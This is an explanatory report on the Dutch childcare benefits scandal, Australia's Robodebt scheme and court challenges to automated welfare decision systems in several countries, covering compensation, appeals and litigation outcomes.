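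The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated how the tax authority used personal data, not whether parents owed the money. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million, mainly for unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality, including in the risk model. It imposed another fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 for the FSV blacklist. Neither fine changed any parent's benefit decision. By then the tax authority had shut down both the risk model and the blacklist, and a court had stopped SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

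### Who counts as a victim?

The government decided in December 2020 to pay at least €30,000 to every parent it recognized as a victim, and later added help with debts, payments for children and compensation for further losses. It has recognized more than 40,000 parents, including many who were harmed by the strict rule but never explicitly accused of fraud. Palmen has overseen this program as state secretary for most of the time since December 2024.

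In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute is about old letters from the tax authority, which often stopped an allowance on the grounds that the parent had not answered them. If the authority later could not prove that it had sent the letters, this could help the parent gain recognition as a victim. Postal records now show that it had sent standard letters in some of these cases.

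Palmen rejected the figure in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). She wrote that the records show that the office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Assessors also considered, for example, whether the office had asked for far too many documents or cut the allowance over a trivial irregularity. She argued that only a complete reassessment, including each parent's own account, could show who would still qualify. She refused to order one because it would cause delay and distress, and because the government had promised parents they could keep the money.

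Her reply gives good reason to doubt that all 20,000 parents were wrongly recognized, but she offered no lower estimate and ruled out the only exercise she said could produce one. Some of the payments were probably mistaken. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reports that a district court found, "with present knowledge", that a family that had received almost €700,000 had not been a victim of biased treatment. The missing records, which had made it harder for parents to defend themselves, later made it harder for the state to tell who had a valid claim.

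The Council of State dealt with a related case on 25 November 2026, in which a woman had asked for the payment due to parents wrongly given the O/GS label. The benefits office refused, saying its systems contained no sign that she had ever had the label, and she objected that she could not check this. According to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), the court had the office's staff demonstrate at the hearing how they searched.

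The court decided that the office need not hand over its whole debt collection file, but must disclose the parts that bear on the claim:

- If the office once refused the parent a personal payment plan for some other reason, it must provide the documents that show this.
- If there is no sign that she asked for such a plan, but she did have a standard one, it must provide the papers about the standard plan.
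- If the file contains neither, it must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to the parent's own evidence.

The office has ten weeks to investigate the woman's case and make a new decision, and then the court will give its final ruling. She may still lose, because she may never have been labelled. But the office can no longer defeat a claim like hers just by reporting that it found nothing. Parents needed much the same protection in 2014, when the office told them their evidence was inadequate without saying why.

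### The wait for compensation

The government's September 2026 progress report covers the first half of the year. Palmen reports in the covering letter, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), that assessors had finished nearly all the basic assessments of who was a victim. The main backlog is now in claims for losses beyond the standard payment, such as a lost home or income. The Ministerie van Financiën expects about 26,000 of these claims in total.

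In January 2025, a government committee recommended giving parents two simpler routes to compensation, both using the same generous standard amounts. The aim was to pay people faster, according to a government letter (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The older route, in which a committee assessed actual losses, would have taken another ten to twenty years. The new routes are SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, and MijnHerstel, a government website. A third option, an individual calculation, opened in late September 2026.

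| Route | How it works | Speed in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SGH | The parent tells her story, and the foundation works out an amount | About three months to an offer, after a queue in some regions |
| MijnHerstel | The parent enters her losses online | No queue, and an offer possible after a month |
| Individual calculation | The parent must show what caused her losses and how large they were | Unknown |

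Four in five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), although the ministry had hoped more would use its faster website. SGH completes about 300 claims a month but needs to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. At the current rate, the roughly 7,250 claims SGH had in early July would alone take two years. Moinat (2026) put the wait before SGH takes up a claim at 180 days in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a parliamentary question based on a report in *Trouw*.

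Understandably, parents who have spent years fighting a government office would rather tell their story to a foundation than fill in a government form. By early July, also, only about 75 of the roughly 2,300 parents registered with MijnHerstel had signed an agreement, although it had dealt with just over 500 of them.

About 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on their further losses when the Council of State ruled on the delays on 2 December 2026. In mid-August the benefits office was working on 2,770 of the claims, roughly one in six. Parents can go to court over a late decision, and a judge normally sets a new deadline and orders the office to pay a penalty for each day it is late. In June the Council of State had set the penalty at zero, reasoning that penalties no longer made the office decide faster.

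Some lower courts disagreed. One set a longer deadline and a penalty of €50 a day, up to €15,000 (Rechtspraak, 2026). A second court also kept imposing penalties, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026).

In December the Council of State confirmed its approach. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) explains that the office still has the statutory two weeks to decide, which the court considers unrealistic, but that until 3 June 2027 it owes no penalty for missing that deadline. Late decisions on objections still incur a penalty of €100 a day after an extra 60 weeks.

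The court called fines counterproductive at present, and it is probably right that they won't create more assessors. But parents with claims now have a deadline that nobody expects the office to meet, and the office faces no financial penalty for missing it. The court accepted that this is hard to reconcile with effective legal protection and will return to the question after June. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that a bill the cabinet sent to parliament in October would clarify deadlines and support for parents. Clearer rules won't shorten the queue, though, unless more people work on the claims.

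### The children's claim

Also on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one of the mothers. The benefits office had reclaimed her allowance for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017. It deducted part of the money from her other benefits, including rent and health insurance, so each new demand made it harder for her to pay the previous one. The state had accepted liability to the mother but argued that her children were owed nothing beyond the payment they had already received under a scheme for victims' children.

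The court agreed with part of the state's argument. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains that the rules the state had broken in its treatment of the mother protect the parent who applies for the allowance, so breaking them did not automatically make the state liable to her children. But the state also owed the children a duty of care. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child required it to take their interests into account, and it could have foreseen that eight years of demands would push the family into serious financial trouble.

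The judges called the case exceptional and stressed that other victims' children cannot assume that the state is liable to them too. The ruling is an interim judgment (Van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*), and the court has not yet decided how much harm the children suffered. The court strongly advised both sides to try to settle. On 3 December members of parliament put questions to Palmen about this ruling and the one on the O/GS label (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

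Proving the amount of a family's losses can take years. In 2023, a court in Almelo ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards a couple from Nijverdal whom the authorities had wrongly labelled as fraudsters. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent examination has linked the parents' and children's psychological harm to the scandal. Their lawyer believes this is the first time such a link has been established in a civil case. Three years after the ruling, the family was still fighting for compensation for its actual losses.

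## Why did Robodebt continue after tribunals ruled against it?

The Dutch parents lost partly because their country's highest administrative court accepted the rule behind their debts. In Australia, a tribunal rejected the government's method in hundreds of cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else.

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that, from 2015 to 2019, compared tax records with the earnings welfare recipients had reported and billed them for supposed overpayments. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney, a law professor, sat on the tribunal and made some of the main rulings against the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later examined how the scheme had lasted so long.

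### How averaging produced a debt

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income. She reports this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment. Robodebt divided such totals evenly over the stated period, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights.

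Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no income, she was entitled to the full A$600. An income of A$500 would have reduced that to A$400, so she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total. A 10% penalty, which the scheme often added, brings the bill to A$2,860. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed no benefit then.

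Income averaging works for someone who earned the same amount throughout the period. According to Carney, the government's own data showed that fewer than one in ten recipients did. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

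Officials had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. A summary of the commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of the debts that officials calculated by averaging differed from the amounts they calculated by hand.

### Why the debts were unlawful

The law allowed income averaging only in defined situations. Staff had occasionally used it more widely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her income was steady. Robodebt treated the average as enough proof by itself. An annual total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it can't show that the government overpaid her then.

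The scheme also moved the burden of proof to the recipient. According to the commission's report, extracted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers previously examined a person's file and used their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the recipient got the tax office's figure and had to go online to disprove it, sometimes for work she had done five years earlier. If she didn't respond, the scheme used the average.

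In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. A letter might simply have gone to an old address, but the scheme treated the lack of a response as a reason to raise a debt.

Because staff had so little work left to do, the government could raise as many as 20,000 debts a week, up from about 20,000 a year. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department started deducting money from their payments. The department could also take former recipients' tax refunds. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials not collect a disputed debt during a review unless legislation expressly allows it, which is close to a stay.

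### What happened when people appealed

A recipient first had to ask for an internal review by a departmental officer. If she had found her old payslips, the reviewer could correct her debt without considering whether averaging was lawful. She could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which offered independent merits review in two tiers, only after the internal review. Carney estimated that about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

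People who reached the tribunal usually won. The commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. A minister put the number at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In another 114 cases, the tribunal accepted averaging without addressing the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful.

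On 8 March 2017 Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. He made four more rulings against the scheme that year. The government didn't appeal any of them and kept averaging other people's incomes. A tribunal ruling changes the decision under review but, unlike a court judgment, doesn't set a binding precedent.

An appeal by the government would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where hearings and decisions were public. First-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. Recipients preparing their own appeals therefore couldn't look up Carney's reasoning, and journalists couldn't count how often the government lost.

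Carney thinks the government deliberately avoided appeals to keep the rulings out of sight, but the evidence about his first ruling also suggests neglect. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read that ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. But she had sent the department's chief lawyer a much shorter list of tribunal cases about the scheme, which by May 2017 included Carney's ruling and a note that there were no grounds for an appeal. If the department had no grounds to dispute the ruling, it had little excuse for continuing the scheme.

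### How officials avoided the legal question

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from its proposal but kept the method. According to the version that went to cabinet, the way officials assessed income would not change.

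By January 2017 the scheme was attracting a lot of public criticism, and the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, had staff stop work on his request because she worried the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

The Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, asked Social Services for its legal advice. According to the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Social Services obtained a new, more favourable opinion and at first withheld its 2014 advice. It later sent both, with a false assurance that Human Services had adjusted the process to meet the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report relied heavily on Social Services' statement that the scheme was lawful, and officials then cited the report to defend the scheme.

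In 2018 the chief lawyer at Human Services told Renée Leon, the department's new head, about one of Carney's rulings. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" and requested a copy. The lawyer sent it and said the department had made no error. The commission concluded that the lawyer knew how weak the legal position was, but that admitting it would have meant explaining why she hadn't said so in 2017.

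In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that income averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the advice but did not have it finalized or act on it.

The commission blamed pressure to save money and a culture in which officials were afraid to pass on bad news. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. Admitting in 2017 that averaging was unlawful would have meant giving up the projected savings and repaying people. The scheme eventually saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, including the cost of winding it back.

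### Why *Masterton* and *Amato* changed the outcome

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court for judicial review of her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt five days later, and later wiped it. Courts generally won't decide a dispute that no longer exists, so once she owed nothing, the government could argue that there was no need to rule on averaging. A government can do this with each person who sues while continuing to bill everyone else.

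The commission found that Human Services was trying to avoid a court ruling on the scheme's legality. In March 2019 Leon asked the Ombudsman to remove a section on that question from a follow-up report, arguing that it could prejudice the court's decision in Masterton's case, and the Ombudsman removed it. Late that month the government's own solicitors advised in draft that Masterton had good prospects of winning.

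Deanna Amato brought a similar case in June 2019, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, represented both women. By this time the government's solicitors had recommended getting advice on the whole scheme from a senior lawyer, possibly the Solicitor-General. Human Services took five months to prepare the request. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September, and another lawyer then advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

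The minister responsible, Stuart Robert, didn't learn of the opinion for another five weeks. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. Eight days later the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid, with the government's consent, and ordered the government to pay interest on the tax refund it had taken from her.

The two Federal Court cases changed the policy before a judge had ruled on it. Human Services could accept a loss in the tribunal because the ruling was private and affected one debt, whereas a Federal Court judgment would have been public and applied to the same practice in other cases. The government had to ask lawyers outside the department whether it could win before deciding whether to defend the claims.

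### The class actions

A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, began on the day of Robert's announcement. An Australian class action normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, so it covered people who had never appealed, including many who had paid. Cancelling the lead claimant's debt couldn't end the case, because another member could take her place. The court also had to approve any settlement.

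The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, without admitting liability. nestegg's *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn* reports that the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, put the total value at A$1.2 billion, of which only A$112 million was compensation. Most of the rest was refunds of people's own money or debts the government would no longer collect. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

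The second settlement came from *Knox v Commonwealth*, an appeal against the first settlement that relied on evidence from the royal commission about what officials had known. In September 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government would pay another A$475 million. She said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The total is up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*.

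This time people had to register to be paid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told class members that they would lose their right to claim compensation if they did not do so by 6 March 2026. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share the money, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Fewer than a quarter of the people who received a debt will receive a share, although some of the others may not have been eligible.

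Members could choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and that individual assessments will take longer.

Without a change in the law, people still on benefits might have lost part of their payments because Robodebt compensation counted as income. The government took the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill to parliament in September 2026 to prevent this. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that changes to social security, veterans' payments and disability insurance would come first. The government planned to propose the income tax exemption before the end of the 2026–27 financial year.

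### What the government has changed

Australia's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The government has done much more to improve individual appeals than to regulate automation.

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish important first-tier tribunal decisions | Done, under a new tribunal |
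| Require officials to help the Ombudsman's investigations | Parliament passed a law in 2025 |
| Bring back the Administrative Review Council | Done |
| Explain automation in plain language on departmental websites | Partly done: Services Australia published its first statement in February 2025 |
| Open business rules and algorithms to independent experts | No general requirement |
| Consider a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review | The government has promised a framework but not enacted one |
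| Consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Not done |

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. Its leaders must refer systemic problems to department heads, ministers or the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on how government decisions are reviewed. The tribunal's annual reports must include these referrals and the responses to them. The council began an inquiry into social security appeals in May 2025. These changes would have made it much harder to ignore Carney's 2017 ruling.

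They still depend on there being a decision to appeal, and on somebody appealing it. Carney points out that people generally can't get a review of an automated step that contributes to a decision but isn't the decision itself. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the system for penalizing jobseekers was operating unlawfully. Parliament had replaced an automatic penalty with one that required an official to consider the person's circumstances, but nobody had programmed the change into the software.

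A public ruling doesn't guarantee correct payments either. In 2024 the tribunal found that the government had for years assigned some earnings to the wrong fortnight. A recipient took the case to the Full Federal Court, which confirmed that the practice had been unlawful until a 2020 change in the law, though for different reasons. Parliament then retrospectively made the practice lawful and offered those affected up to A$600 each. Recalculating every payment would have been very difficult because many payslips didn't show which days a person had worked. But under the offer, people received a standard sum whatever their loss.

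### Plans for a general law

The government consulted on rules for automated decisions from November 2024 to January 2025. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) summarized the responses that August. Carney notes that the consultation paper left out the monitoring body.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (March 2026) states that an automated system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The note tells officials to consider this when they propose new laws. The guidance might not have stopped Robodebt, because Human Services introduced averaging without asking parliament for a new law.

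Ministers announced in July 2026 that they would develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues) put the attorney-general in charge but gave no draft rules or date for legislation.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review. Chaney argues that the government acts only after a scandal and only in the area where it happened, as it did with an aged care tool whose results officials could not override.

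The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out both of the commission's recommendations on automation, including the monitoring body. For a fault like Robodebt's, that body would probably matter more than the right to review, because recipients already had that right and hundreds won without stopping the scheme. The governing Labor Party has a majority in the House of Representatives, so Chaney's private member's bill can't pass there without its support.

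## When have courts stopped or changed a welfare algorithm?

The Australian government abandoned income averaging when it was about to lose *Amato* in the Federal Court. Courts in the United States, the Netherlands and South Africa have ruled against systems that set benefits, end them or pick people to investigate. Claimants usually won because of a defective letter, an improperly made rule or a breach of privacy, and seldom had to prove that a model was inaccurate.

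| Case | What the system does or did | Winning ground | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho | Set yearly care budgets | Inadequate notice, then an unreliable tool and weak appeals | Earlier budgets restored, but no fair replacement by late 2025 | Cuts in 2011, first injunction in 2012 |
| *Ledgerwood*, Arkansas | Set hours of home care | Faulty rule-making | Formula barred, then a new rule | Cuts from 2016, general ban in 2018 |
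| *Bauserman*, Michigan | Accused unemployed people of fraud | Due process | $20 million settlement | Accusations from 2013, automated findings stopped in 2015, settlement in 2022 |
| *A.M.C. v. Smith*, Tennessee | Ended Medicaid coverage | Medicaid law, due process and disability law | Ruling that the state had broken the law | Terminations from 2019, ruling in 2024 |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Flagged people for fraud checks | Right to private life | System stopped | Legal basis from 2014, stopped in 2020 |
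| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | Refuses a monthly grant | Constitutional right to social assistance | Rules declared invalid, appeal pending | Rules from 2022, ruling in 2025 |
| Family benefits scoring, France | Selects recipients for checks | None yet | No ruling by the end of 2025 | Scoring since 2010, case filed in 2024 |

### Why notice and rule-making claims are easier to win

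Idaho uses Medicaid money to help adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. In July 2011 the state's health department sent participants new yearly budgets calculated by a software tool. In a complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), a civil liberties group, the claimants alleged that the department had cut some budgets by as much as 42% and treated its method as a secret.

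The letters gave each person a budget but did not explain why it had fallen. A federal judge stopped the cuts and restored the earlier budgets until the department could write an adequate letter. He rejected all three versions the department proposed. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains that, in the third, an assessor could tick a box to show that she had "verified" a man's improvement at dressing himself, without disclosing that she had relied entirely on someone else's comments. The man would then not know whose account to dispute.

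In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a severely disabled person needed at home. The state replaced their assessments with a computer formula, which the claimants alleged cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, argued that the state had not properly told the public that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula until it had made the rule properly.

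Claims like these have several advantages over an attack on a model's accuracy. The claimant already has the letter, and a rule-making notice is a public document, so she needs neither the source code nor an expert. She also doesn't have to show that her own budget was wrong, because she is entitled to a proper explanation either way. The judge can compare the document with the legal standard instead of choosing between two statisticians, and may also be more willing to order a better letter or a public consultation than to redesign a model or make the state spend more.

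The weakness of a ruling on procedure is that the agency can correct the procedure and keep the formula. The Arkansas department got an emergency rule approved the same week as the judge's order, using a power to make urgent rules without public notice. The judge suspended the rule, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and found the department in contempt (*DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018).

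The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019 because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of the judge's order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Chief Justice Dan Kemp disagreed, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented the order "by running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By then the department had made a new rule with the proper procedure and the judge had lifted the ban, so the Supreme Court dismissed the dispute over the old formula as moot, according to Justia.

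### What claimants found inside the systems

Idaho's tool started with a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer on an assessment form. For one claimant, K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. That came to $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other needs.

The claimants' lawyers questioned the department's staff under oath about where these amounts came from. The department had begun with 3,512 past records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the others had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one gave a person a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. One region of the state was substantially underrepresented.

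Staff knew that the tool needed recalibrating every year, but the department had not done this. It had also never checked how many people received too little, although its own employees estimated that 10% to 15% did. The department had once let staff reconsider the tool's budgets, and 62% of the budgets they reviewed went up. The tool's overall error rate was probably lower, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to seek a review. The department had since abolished these reviews, which made the remaining appeals more important.

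The appeal process was poor. One of two managers reviewed the file first and could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no rule defined. She gave no reasons when she refused. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget. Almost 39% of the people in the program had no legal guardian or conservator, and the department did not specifically pay anyone to help them appeal.

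The department also barred people from copying their assessment booklets or using them at hearings, because a publisher held the copyright. People could only look at parts of them. Assessors scored each person's abilities in these booklets, which were about 20 pages long, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up. An error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

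In March 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in breach of due process. He applied the balancing test from *Mathews* to the appeals and ordered the department to produce four plans within 90 days:

- to let people see the parts of the booklet they needed and use them at a hearing;
- to make sure that everyone had a suitable representative before the department confirmed a cut;
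- to define "health and safety" and the evidence needed to prove it;
- to improve the tool and test it regularly.

Of these cases, the Idaho ruling comes closest to a successful challenge to a model's accuracy, but the judge relied heavily on the department's own records and admissions. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool. He left that question open and told the parties to work out a plan together.

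In Arkansas, the claimants' side found that the software vendor had used a version of the formula that left out diabetes-related problems and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave some people too few hours. But the judge barred the formula because of how the state had adopted it, not because of these errors.

The worst error rates came from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to look for discrepancies between claims and employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could average a worker's earnings, though over three months instead of a year. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take wages and tax refunds.

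Unemployed workers and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. It later reviewed 22,427 of those findings and found that 93% were wrong. A larger review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part.

Tennessee's system for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, went live in 2019. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal judge found that the system had failed to load some people's data correctly, assigned some people to the wrong household, and ended coverage without considering every category a person might qualify under. The judge also found that the state had denied some people a fair hearing.

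### How SyRI lost because it was secret

SyRI combined personal data from different Dutch public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil society groups sued in 2018 but never got to inspect the risk model. The government refused to reveal the model or its indicators, arguing that people would use them to avoid detection.

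In February 2020, the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but it could not verify how SyRI produced its results or whether the system discriminated against people in poorer areas. The law also didn't require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

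Secrecy usually protects a government in these disputes. But Article 8 requires the state to justify interfering with someone's private life, so the burden of proof in effect fell on the government, which had the evidence, and the court did not have to find that SyRI was inaccurate. Spain's Supreme Court dealt with secrecy more directly in 2025, when it ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets an electricity discount.

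The Dutch government didn't appeal, and it stopped using SyRI for everyone, including people who didn't know that SyRI had analyzed their data. This was a more complete systemic remedy than anything the American claimants achieved. But the ruling covered only the SyRI legislation, not the separate model the tax authority was using for childcare benefits. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets public and private bodies share and analyze data in partnerships against crime and fraud.

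### The challenge in France

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, gives recipients a risk score and uses it to choose whose claims to inspect. In October 2024 fifteen organizations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argue that it uses personal data disproportionately, in breach of the GDPR. They also argue that it discriminates, because a low income or certain disability benefits can raise a person's score. The court had not ruled by the end of 2025.

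In France, an agency that bases a decision on an algorithm must disclose this, and since July 2020 a claimant has been able to have the decision annulled if the agency did not. The French contribution to *Denial of a Bonus* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), which compares how different countries would handle an automated refusal, describes this rule.

This rule may be of little use against CNAF. The score determines whose file an inspector opens, but the inspector decides whether the person was overpaid, so the fund can argue that no decision about benefits is based on the score. The organizations are challenging the scoring itself, which is harder to win but would help everyone the fund scores if it succeeds.

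### South Africa's ruling and the appeal

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. New rules in April 2022 required people to apply online and relied on automated checks of government databases and bank accounts. If the two checks conflicted, the bank check overrode the database check.

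Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, partly because of the automated checks and partly because the same rules lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month. The charity Black Sash challenged that limit in June, and a settlement raised it to R624 by August, but the automated checks remained.

Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her cousin to pay for a relative's funeral. The bank check shows the payment but not what it was for. The money puts her over the limit, so she loses that month's grant. She can appeal online to a tribunal, but the rules bar any evidence she did not provide when she applied.

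Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023 with 79 personal testimonies. They also relied on a 2021 university study suggesting that the government was rejecting 35% of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million people, because of outdated unemployment data. The study predates the 2022 rules, so it is weak evidence of the exact error rate under those rules. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), the claimants now say that the databases' wrongful exclusion rate is 33% and that 99% of appeals fail.

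In January 2025, the High Court ruled for the applicants in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The judge, Twala (2025), accepted that the government needs safeguards against fraud and error, but not safeguards meant to save money by excluding people who qualify. He held that "income" means regular money from work or investments, so a gift from a cousin doesn't count. He found the online-only process unlawful and struck down the bank and database checks.

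In the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, the government defended the checks partly by arguing that people they wrongly excluded could appeal, although it had already conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow and should allow new evidence. Its other main arguments were about workload and cost. According to *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026), a lawyer for the grants agency said that having humans process all of the about 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis". The Treasury estimated that the changes the claimants want would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year.

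Scale is a reasonable argument for automating the first decision, but a much weaker one for excluding people who can't apply online, and several judges pressed the government on this. The cost estimate is also mostly for raising the grant and the income limit, not for letting people explain a bank deposit.

The appeal court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends a South African court's order, so the claimants were still waiting for the changes almost two years after winning. The case has also delayed the government's plan for a permanent income support policy, because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment.

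### Does litigation work?

Lawsuits have been better at stopping harm than at producing a fair system. Idaho is the clearest example. In a settlement approved in January 2017, the state agreed to replace its budget tool and to let people keep the higher budgets they had received under the earlier system until the new tool was ready. Courthouse News reported at the time that developing the new tool might take two years.

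The department chose a new assessment called the SIS-A after a working group that included the claimants' lawyers had compared three options. In 2021 the lawyers asked for its user manual so that people could check how assessors had scored them. The organization that owned the SIS-A refused. The judge ordered disclosure in some cases, and the owner stopped working with Idaho. The state had now lost two assessment tools because people could not fully examine them, and it had to start again.

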